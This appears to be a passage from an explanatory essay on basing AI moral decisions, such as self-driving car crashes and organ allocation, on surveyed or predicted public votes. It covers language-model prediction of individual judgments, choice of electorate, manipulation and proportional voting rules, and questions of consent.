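The fitted model would give group membership a weight of about zero, as it would for someone who didn't care about the groups. Small differences in other features would then determine who gets each kidney. If the group 1 patient would live slightly longer in each of 100 pairs, the system would give group 1 all 100 kidneys. Someone who wanted a 50–50 split would have helped to produce this result, even though the model got none of their answers wrong.

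The proofs use small constructed examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does. A survey could also detect a wish for proportionality by telling people how many kidneys each group has already received, because someone with that wish would then favor the group that had received less than its share. The system would have to keep the same count when it made real decisions.

Another solution is to ask people about the results of whole policies, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) did for heart transplants. Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, and the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities. The 26 participants, from academic communities,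 answered about 40 questions each. Linear models of their preferences matched 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions, and language models that also read participants' explanations did no better.

The researchers averaged the weights and searched for an allocation policy that scored well on them. In a simulation based on 2019 US data, the policy raised the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities to 66.2%, from 58.8% under the existing rules. A policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 60.8%. The weight on this group's transplant rate averaged only 0.09 out of a total of 1, but even a small weight could influence the policy because the rate was one of the listed results.

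Asking people about policies doesn't solve every problem with linear models. A linear model with a positive weight on a group's transplant rate always scores a higher rate as better, so it can't represent the view that the group's rate should rise only until it equals everyone else's. To represent that view, the designer would have to add the gap between the groups as a separate feature.

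## Using language models to supply the missing judgments

A designer who adds features one at a time will always leave some out. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, doesn't need a list of features because it reads the dilemma as text. The description can mention that a patient's obesity has a genetic cause, or that someone pushed the pedestrian into the road. The model has also learned from a lot of writing in which people argue about right and wrong, so it starts with some information about how people would judge the case. A few answers might then be enough to adapt it to one person.

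A hierarchical model uses an explicit formula to set how far its predictions for a person move toward the group. With a language model, the "group" is the people who wrote the training text, and the developer's later training modifies their influence. Nobody can look up how much the person's own answers affected the prediction.

A designer therefore has to test the predictions, and many published tests are easier than the task. A model can match what people think on average without matching any particular person. It can also predict a person's answers to familiar questions but fail on new kinds of cases, which are the ones where a voting system would rely on it.

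### Matching the average

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 dilemmas in the Moral Machine's style. For each of nine factors, the researchers measured how much changing the factor, such as from young to elderly, altered the chance that a model would choose an option. They computed the distance between each model's nine numbers and those of the website's visitors. A distance of zero would mean a perfect match with the visitors' average preferences, but if a factor split the visitors evenly, it wouldn't show which visitors were on which side.

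*SimBench* (2025) is a collection of tests in which a model predicts how a group's answers divide among the options. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people differ. Models also had the most trouble predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups. Both results are a problem for predicting moral votes, because votes are needed mainly where people disagree. Models that scored higher on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning also tended to score higher on *SimBench* (a correlation of 0.94), so newer models may well do better.

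A model that matches people's average ratings can also stop matching them when the wording changes. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that those scenarios were too similar to the models' training text. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each. 374 Americans rated either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

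| | Correlation with people's averages, original wording | Correlation with people's averages, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

One original scenario described someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully," people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, did no better than Llama.

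The near-perfect correlations in the first column are less impressive than they look, because people's average rating for every original scenario was either at least 2.4 or below −1.9. A rater that only sorted the scenarios into good and bad would have reached a correlation of 0.99. The new versions were harder partly because many fell in the disputed middle of the scale. Some were also rather silly, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito."

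All four models are now old, and current ones would probably respond to the word "rightfully." The method is still worth copying. A designer could change one morally important detail in a dilemma and check whether the predicted votes change as real people's votes do.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce people's disagreement either. The standard deviation of ratings for the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners was 2.93 among people, which is very large on this scale, and 0.07 across GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings.

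### Twenty answers about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well language models predict an individual's judgments. It used data from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients, apparently in the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, where the patients differed only in age, number of dependents and drinks per week. The researchers put 20 of a person's answers into the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds, and had the model predict the other 20. This method, called few-example prompting, leaves the model itself unchanged.

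The examples led to little or no systematic improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, in a task where random guessing gets 50%. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82% when people had to choose a patient, and 76% when they could also decline to choose.

The comparison favors the small network, though. With three features and 20 answers, there are more answers than weights, so the language model's general knowledge could add little. Describing each patient in a paragraph would have tested that knowledge more fairly, but the small network couldn't have read the descriptions. Still, a designer can't assume that a language model will learn a pattern from 20 examples just because the pattern is simple enough for ordinary fitting to find.

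Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, worked better. The researchers trained models on 3,960 answers, three-quarters of the dataset. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and never declined to choose. Training brought them closer to people on both counts. Accuracy rose substantially, but the models still got a large portion of the scenarios wrong. Some of that gain may come from learning what most people favor, such as giving the kidney to the lighter drinker, rather than how participants differ.

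Another approach uses the language model only to read the scenarios. In *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), 101 people judged 300 written scenarios in which someone kills, deceives or breaks the law under varying circumstances. A language model extracted yes-or-no features from each scenario, and an ordinary statistical fit found their weights. Agreement with the majority's judgments was about 60%, roughly double that of a language model asked directly. The weights describe a majority, but a designer could fit them to one person instead. With many features, there could again be more weights than answers.

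### Reading accuracy against a person's own consistency

Whether 82% is good depends on how accurately one could predict answers without knowing anything about the person, and on how often the person would give the same answer again. The clearest figures for both come from a study of survey questions, not moral dilemmas. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built a simulation of each of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in surveys. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

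| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Person's demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Person's interview | 69.4% |
| Person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation is 72.8% accurate, which is 92% of the 79.5% accuracy of participants' own repeated answers. But guessing the most common answer for every participant would be 59.3% accurate, or 75% on the same measure. The simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to participants' own consistency.

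Even this is too generous, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time repeats their first answer only 82% of the time, but a model that knew the usual answer would be right 90% of the time. If all the survey's questions were yes-or-no and everyone were equally consistent, self-agreement of 79.5% would put the limit on accuracy at about 88%, and the simulation would have covered a bit less than half the distance to it. Many of the questions have more than two answers, so this is only a rough estimate.

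Using demographic traits to predict people's answers was almost no better than guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues also had the model answer without any information about the person. For a subset of 200 participants, the demographic simulations agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations that used interview and survey answers agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, which is good evidence that they captured something specific to the person.

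Other tests have been less encouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tried to reproduce individuals' answers to personality questionnaires, but in many cases the predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. Their average error could still be low, because most people are fairly typical. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people on one question from correlations across questions within one person. The second kind can be high even when a simulation can't tell people apart. For example, if nearly everyone thinks killing is worse than lying and lying is worse than being late, a simulation that gives everyone the average ratings will correlate well with each person's ratings.

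A language model should also have to beat simpler methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) sets four such methods as a minimum standard, the first of which is to predict the most common answer to each question. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the best prompted language model predicted 52.1% of answers correctly, compared with 46.6% for the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The random forest had learned from about 960 other people's answers to the same questions, while the language models had seen none. In Park and colleagues' study, decision trees that had also learned from other people's answers reached 72.6%, practically the same as Claude. The comparison is reasonably fair for a voting system, which collects many people's answers anyway, so a language model is mainly worth using for questions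 nobody has answered.

Good individual predictions can still give inaccurate totals. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated answers varied only 87% as much as the real ones, measured by standard deviation, even when they were based on interviews and surveys. Answers based on demographic traits alone varied 70% as much. As with shrinkage, the views most likely to be missed are the unusual ones.

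### Weights that people can edit

A list of 23 weights means little to the person it describes. *From Weights to Words* (July 2026) puts such a model into words and lets the person correct it. The method learns someone's weights from choices between two options, but it uses a few dimensions that a language model has found and can describe. In one experiment, 450 people judged everyday moral dilemmas, and in a parallel one, 449 people chose between movies.

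The program showed participants its conclusions about their three top-ranked dimensions. In one condition, they confirmed or removed each conclusion. In another, they rated each dimension on a five-level scale, and the program converted each rating into a weight.

The researchers compared the model with meaningful dimensions to one with the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. Both had equally few weights to learn, so any advantage for the first would have to come from what its dimensions meant. The researchers tested the models on held-out choices, prioritizing unseen pairs and then pairs on which two models predicted opposite answers. The meaningful dimensions improved the predictions, and participants' corrections improved them further. Testing on pairs where models disagree identifies the better model efficiently, but the gain would be smaller on ordinary dilemmas.

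A single correction could provide as much information as several answers. In an earlier example, a visitor spared three adults crossing on red over one crossing on green, then a child on green over an adult on red. Those two answers couldn't show whether the visitor cared about children or about the law. If the program displays "You give priority to people who cross legally" and the visitor removes that statement, the weight on legality becomes zero. The only weights that still produce score gaps of 2 and 1 are then 1 for each person and an extra 1 for each child. The model now predicts that this visitor would spare a child on red over an adult on green, and this time the prediction is based on the visitor's own view.

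People may be wrong about themselves, however. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI assistants with the responses they rated highly. Length, formatting and other features missing from the survey were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the qualities it asked about. With a median of six conversations per participant, personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11.

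If moral choices are similar, someone might remove the statement "You favor women over men" even though their choices clearly show that they do. The correction would make the model worse at predicting that person's choices, but it might make the vote better, since people can disown a tendency once they see it. A designer has to decide in advance whether the choices or the correction should count. This conflict largely didn't arise in *From Weights to Words* because the corrections improved accuracy on average. Some participants may have accepted statements just because the program had already written them.

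Summarizing a person's answers in words loses some information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), written descriptions of people's values kept at least 70% of the useful information in their example answers, and contained more of it than demographic traits did. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites another dataset in which a summary did worse than the full set of answers. A system could avoid most of the loss by showing people the summary but predicting from their original answers.

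### The same person, a new kind of question

Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21. The two-hour interviews and long survey had improved predictions of people's attitudes, but they didn't help predict how generous people were. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behavior when something is at stake.

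*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for health care dilemmas. Language models reliably simulated some stages of people's moral thinking but differed systematically from people on the consequential decisions, which are the kind a predicted vote is supposed to settle.

Tests on "new" cases often use cases that closely resemble the old ones. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested its system on people and products it had not seen before, which is stricter than usual. But every question still showed a product and a price and asked whether the person would buy it, so the researchers limit their conclusion to that task. A model that predicts Moral Machine answers for new combinations of the same twenty characters would have passed a comparable test, but it might still fail when a dilemma includes someone outside that set, such as a cyclist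 with a broken leg.

To test whether a language model can use a person's values in one domain to predict their judgments in another, researchers could ask the same people about kidneys and food donations, then have the model predict each person's food-donation answers from their kidney answers alone. They should then repeat the test with a stranger's kidney answers in the prompt. If the predictions are just as accurate, the model is not using the person's values. Participants would also have to answer the food-donation questions twice, some days apart, because their consistency about kidneys may be a poor guide to their consistency about food.

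## Whose values the result represents

A designer who could predict everyone's answers would still have to decide whose answers to count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any system meant to follow society's moral views depends on three choices:

- standing, or whose views count;
- measurement, or how to find out what those views are;
- aggregation, or how to combine them.

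Designers can't leave these choices to the system, because it can't learn from anyone until they are made. Democracies have the same problem. In the United States, women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum illustrates standing with a car's speed. Driving fast benefits the people inside, while driving slowly saves energy, which benefits nearly everyone else. A car that learned its driving style only from its occupants would not take anyone else's values into account. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them, yet Moral Machine users judged whether cars should spare babies, boys and girls.

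The same person can also give different answers depending on how their values are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied this person's driving would waste energy, while one that followed their view of how people ought to drive would save it. Either could arguably reflect the person's real view. Designers of crash systems must similarly decide whether to make people pick a side or let them choose equal treatment.

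The result can depend on whether the system counts people or answers. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from everyone who talked to it on Twitter, so the few users who kept sending it vulgar messages had the most influence. The 2017 voting system gives each voter one weight vector, however many sessions they played. A model fitted to a country's pooled answers gives someone who played ten sessions ten times the weight of someone who played one, unless the researchers correct for it.

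### One dataset, three electorates

Suppose that a website asks people in three countries whether cars should follow some rule, and a million people answer.

| Country | Respondents | Support for the rule | Population | People per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 700,000 | 60% | 100 million | 143 |
| Y | 200,000 | 40% | 400 million | 2,000 |
| Z | 100,000 | 40% | 500 million | 5,000 |

The level of public support depends on the electorate, meaning whose answers count and how much weight each of them gets.

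| Who counts equally | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every respondent | 0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 40% | 54% |
| Every country | (60% + 40% + 40%) / 3 | 47% |
| Every inhabitant | 0.1 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 40% | 42% |

The rule passes in the first country and fails in the other two, so it would lose two to one if each country instead cast a single vote for its majority's choice.

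All of these totals are calculated correctly, and more answers wouldn't show which one to use. Counting respondents equally is the hardest to defend, since it gives X 70% of the influence only because the website was popular there. Counting countries equally makes some sense if countries are responsible for their own traffic laws, but it gives an inhabitant of X five times the influence of an inhabitant of Z. Counting inhabitants equally treats people alike, but it lets Y and Z decide how cars behave on X's roads, where most people disagree with them. It also bases half of the result on the 100,000 website visitors from Z, who may not be typical of that country.

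The designer could let each country decide for its own roads. X would adopt the rule and the others would not, so each country's majority would get its way. But X probably has regions that disagree too, and someone has to decide how far to divide the country. Baum compares this to drawing the boundaries of voting districts, which can change who wins an election without changing anyone's vote.

If designers see the answers before choosing the electorate, they can pick whichever electorate gives the result they want. Announcing the electorate before collecting any answers would prevent this and let people argue about the choice without knowing whom it favors.

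### A crowd or the people affected

Designers can also start from the people a system will affect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls them the stakeholder population and lists ways to hear from them when there are too many to ask individually. Researchers could select a representative group, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives, or each choose someone they trust to speak for them. Self-driving cars affect almost everyone who uses a road, but some systems affect few enough people for researchers to work with them directly.

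Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in a food-donation project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, using a method they named *WeBuildAI*. The nonprofit's volunteers collect surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and take it to organizations that hand it out. Someone has to decide which organization gets each donation, and the nearest one may not need it most.

The voters were donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's own staff. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and some answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted the voters' answers with roughly 90% accuracy. When a donation came in, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count to produce a shortlist for a staff member.

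The people who eat the food had no group of their own, and the groups that were included did not have equal weight. The researchers asked participants how much influence each group should have, and the staff ended up with nearly half and donors with the least. A group with that much weight will win most two-way disputes in which it is united and the others are split. This may be reasonable, since the staff run the service and know it best, but it is far from one person, one vote.

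Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process revealed inconsistencies in how the organization had been making decisions. Their confidence is some evidence that the models were good, although people may also trust a model because they spent hours helping to build it. There is no comparable evidence from the Moral Machine, because its visitors never saw the models that the 2017 system fitted to their answers.

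Involving stakeholders this closely can also change what they want. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) includes interviews with people who run such projects. One, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, said that many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end. A person might begin by wanting resources for their own neighborhood and later consider what would be best for everyone. That is probably an improvement, but a model trained on the person's early answers would still predict votes that favor their neighborhood.

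People may have too little say even when the right people are modeled well. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences, as *WeBuildAI* and the other methods in this family do, is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. A recipient organization that compares two pantries can't use the comparison to say that the nonprofit should recruit more drivers. The paper recommends adding public discussion of the goals and more ways for people to express their priorities.

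### How a majority can win every dispute

Once the designer has chosen an electorate, averaging its members' weights can still leave a minority's values unrepresented. Feffer and colleagues found that minorities are underrepresented even when everyone answers honestly. They also studied what happens when groups choose their answers to influence the result.

In an invented example, 60% of voters care only about the number of lives and 40% care only about whether people crossed legally. Each group reports a weight vector of length 1, with the weight on lives first and the weight on legality second. Dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction.

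| | Majority reports | Minority reports | Average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 37% |
| Majority strategic | (0.75, −0.67) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0) | None |

In the second row, the majority pretends to favor people who cross illegally by exactly enough to cancel the minority's weight on legality. The average then gives legality no weight, which is what the majority wanted. The minority can't counter this because it already puts all of its weight on legality and has fewer voters.

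The second row is an equilibrium, meaning neither group could do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever their model has such an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no such equilibrium exists, and then at least one group always has a reason to change its answers again.

Visitors who play a few rounds on a website are unlikely to coordinate like this, but a campaign group or a car manufacturer could if it knew that the answers would control real cars. In a follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers manipulation more broadly, including attempts to change who is in society. Baum suggests that designers might consider basing a system's ethics on something other than society's combined views.

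### Giving a minority its share

Systems that make many decisions can let different groups win different ones. Chandak and colleagues studied voting rules with the aim that any group that makes up 30% of voters, and agrees in every round, should approve of at least 30% of the decisions. A stronger requirement covers groups that agree only some of the time. If the 30% agree in half of the rounds, they should approve of at least 15% of all decisions.

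Sequential Phragmén is a voting rule that gives voters points when they win. Suppose that 70 voters always want one kind of outcome and 30 always want the opposite. Each decision adds 210 points, split equally among the winning option's supporters, so a win adds 3 points to each majority voter's total or 7 to each minority voter's. The rule chooses the option that would leave its supporters with the lower running total.

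| Decision | Majority voter's total if the majority wins | Minority voter's total if the minority wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Majority |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Majority |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | Minority |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | Majority |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | Majority |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | Minority |

After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three. A majority vote would have given the majority all ten.

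Sequential Phragmén makes each decision without information about later ones, which suits self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Chandak and colleagues proved that two other rules meet stronger requirements, but one needs the number of decisions in advance, and the other needs all the votes before it makes any decision.

Chandak and colleagues also tested the rules on the Moral Machine, using their 197 country models as the voters and the averaged model for comparison. They ran 100 rounds, each with 100 options chosen to produce disagreement, and each country approved only its favorite. This setup is very different from the case of a car that can only swerve or stay on course, and they say their results don't show that such models are fit for automating moral decisions.

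Proportionality leaves more people unhappy with the average decision. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures this loss by adding up, over all decisions, the number of voters who approve. Its weakest guarantee, called justified representation, promises only one decision it likes to any large enough group that always agrees. With the same 70 and 30 voters, the losses in approval are as follows.

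| | Majority and minority wins, 10 decisions | Approval lost | Majority and minority wins, 100 decisions | Approval lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 and 0 | 0% | 100 and 0 | 0% |
| At least one win for the minority | 9 and 1 | 6% | 99 and 1 | 0.6% |
| Proportional share | 7 and 3 | 17% | 70 and 30 | 17% |

Teh proves that this pattern is general. In the worst case, the loss from the weakest guarantee vanishes as decisions greatly outnumber voters, while the loss from stronger guarantees can remain large even over many rounds. But the weakest guarantee can leave a third of the population with only one win in 100 decisions, which is not worth much to them.

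For life-and-death decisions, the bigger problem is that a proportional rule treats identical cases differently. In the example, decisions 2 and 3 could be the same dilemma with the same votes, and a different person would die because it was the minority's turn. A food bank can take turns without wronging anyone much, but a patient denied a kidney this way would have a serious complaint. However, hospitals that broke ties by lottery would also treat identical patients differently.

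A proportional rule also doesn't distinguish minorities that deserve protection from those that don't. If 30% of voters want cars to spare executives over homeless people, 30% of those disputes are decided their way. Most people who worry about the tyranny of the majority want to protect the homeless people in that example, which would require the designer to add a right that no vote can override.

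### A vote where principles run out

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed the vote only for cases that law and agreed principles leave open. The argument for voting in these cases is that a self-driving car will do something anyway, and moral theory offers no agreed answer. In the classic trolley problem, utilitarians divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. Some philosophers who believe in strict moral duties refuse to. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people the same chance of survival. Programmers who pick one of these theories impose it on everyone else. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else."

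Baum replies that designers impose their views anyway when they choose who has standing and how to measure and combine answers. In the example of the three countries, the choice of electorate determines the result. Still, a designer who commits to an electorate in advance has much less control than one who writes the rule directly, and Baum accepts that voting can reduce the designer's influence.

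A more serious difficulty is deciding which questions principles can settle and which should go to a vote. Germany's guidelines settle the question of age, for instance, while the 2017 system left it to the vote. Someone has to make this decision outside the vote.

Some people defend voting because they think a crowd judges better than a few experts. Baum points out that this claim needs a standard for "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and anyone who had such a standard would already have the moral view that the vote was supposed to replace.

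### Survey answers as evidence

Public answers could also inform a decision without determining it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose such a procedure in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, mood or prejudice. Policymakers, with help from ethicists and panels of citizens, then check whether the remaining preferences fit the main moral theories. A preference should influence policy more when more of these theories support it.

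Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine. Utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism (which asks what rules people would choose without knowing who they would be) all reject sparing women over men, so policymakers should ignore that preference however popular it is. Utilitarians and contractualists both favor saving more lives, as does the public, so that preference should count. Age is less clear. In an earlier study of scarce intensive care, people gave priority to infants who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when one would live 40 years and the other 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that age might matter only when the difference is large.

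Their case for listening to the public at all is good. Moral theories rest partly on intuitions, usually those of a small number of philosophers, whose intuitions also shift with the wording of a question. If people in very different cultures share an intuition, and it doesn't come from prejudice, that is some reason to take it seriously. Policies that the public helped to shape are also more legitimate in a democracy.

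Savulescu and colleagues' procedure is weakest in the cases people argue about, where it would be most useful, because it has no method for popular preferences that some theories support and others don't. Without one, policymakers could accept the preferences they already share and call the rest prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues are also too confident in the Moral Machine's data. They infer that its nine average preferences are global because no demographic group reversed any of them, but that comparison can't rule out self-selection.

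OPTN (2022), from the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, describes an exercise in which members of the transplant community ranked the attributes that might go into a single priority score for kidney patients. The score resembles a weight vector, but a committee sets it and has to explain and defend it. The rankings are one source of input, and according to OPTN (2025), the committee also drew on focus groups with patients and organ recovery organizations. By then it had identified 10 attributes that serve five goals and was still working on their weights.

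### Whether popularity gives any authority

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine study useless, and described the idea of settling who lives by sampling people's preferences as "outrageous in the extreme." The basic objection is that a survey can't show that people's preferences are right, however many people answer it. Large majorities once approved of slavery and of denying women the vote.

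Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, adds that the website asked the wrong question. A visitor decides what should happen in one crash, but "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," and it will apply to every crash. Jaques imagines a supermarket parking lot where all the cars spare children at the expense of the elderly. Children could run around safely, while old people would be afraid to go shopping. Jaques also argues that a rule against sparing people who cross illegally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking, and that if cars swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road than on the sidewalk.

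Considering the whole policy also brings up options the website left out, such as guardrails, better crosswalks and clearer sightlines. For crashes that still happen, Jaques suggests that chance might be fairer than any rule about who deserves to live.

The parking lot example is exaggerated, because unavoidable crashes of this kind should be very rare, and a small extra risk would not keep many old people at home. But the rule would still be an official statement that their lives counted for less, and that objection doesn't depend on how often cars crash.

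*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a related worry about systems that copy common behavior. It cites a 2019 survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. Many presumably did so because the services worked badly, and a system that mistook this behavior for their values would help keep such connections necessary. Surveys that ask what *should* happen are less prone to this problem than systems that learn from what people do.

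These arguments are strong reasons not to treat a majority as infallible, but they don't show who should decide instead. Legislators and ethics committees also rely on moral intuitions, and have also endorsed terrible things. Researchers can answer part of Jaques's objection by asking people about whole policies, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants, and lawmakers can protect some rights from any vote.

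In practice, people holding the three positions disagree about fewer cases than their language suggests. No side has a good argument for sparing executives over homeless people, and hardly anyone thinks a car should ignore the number of lives. They disagree about cases such as whether to spare a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old. A system that followed the Moral Machine's average preference for the young would probably spare the child every time. Savulescu and colleagues might toss a coin, and so might Jaques.

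### Consent to a predicted vote

Elections have authority partly because people take part in them. Voters who lose usually accept the result, since they had the same chance as everyone else to affect it. A predicted vote might match what someone would have chosen and still lack this authority.

Medical tools that predict patients' choices are meant for people who can no longer decide for themselves. Most voters can still decide, so predicting their votes mainly saves time, which is a weaker reason for not asking them. Funer and Hempeler note that people may have preferences about *how* others work out what they would want. A person could agree with every prediction a model made and still object to those predictions replacing their vote.

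A patient's predicted choice mainly affects the patient, while a predicted moral vote affects other people, such as a pedestrian who never visited the website. Even if every visitor had agreed to let a model vote for them, that wouldn't mean the pedestrian had agreed.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) concludes that an AI system should not replace voting, even if it is accurate. Consent has to be informed. In an ordinary election, everyone can see that each ballot counts once, but people can't see how a language model weighs what they tell it, so they can't check that it treats them equally. They also can't hold it responsible for the result.

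This is a strong argument against using language models as voters, but a weaker one against the 2017 system. Its designers could publish the average weights, and anyone with a calculator could then check a decision. But few people could check how the software fitted a million weight vectors. The company that used the system would still be accountable for what its cars did.

Models can also outlast the views they represent. Elections are repeated every few years, but a model fitted to someone's answers from 2016 could still be used to vote on their behalf after they had changed their mind or died. To keep representing people, a system would have to ask everyone again from time to time and let them withdraw their models.

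Consent could instead come from a real vote on the system itself. A legislature, or the public in a referendum, could debate the list of features, the electorate and the rights that no result may override before adopting or rejecting the system. The pedestrian would have the same say in that decision as any other citizen. The public would then have chosen predicted votes as a way to make decisions, much as it might choose a lottery, and nobody would have to treat each prediction as if it were an act of the person it described.
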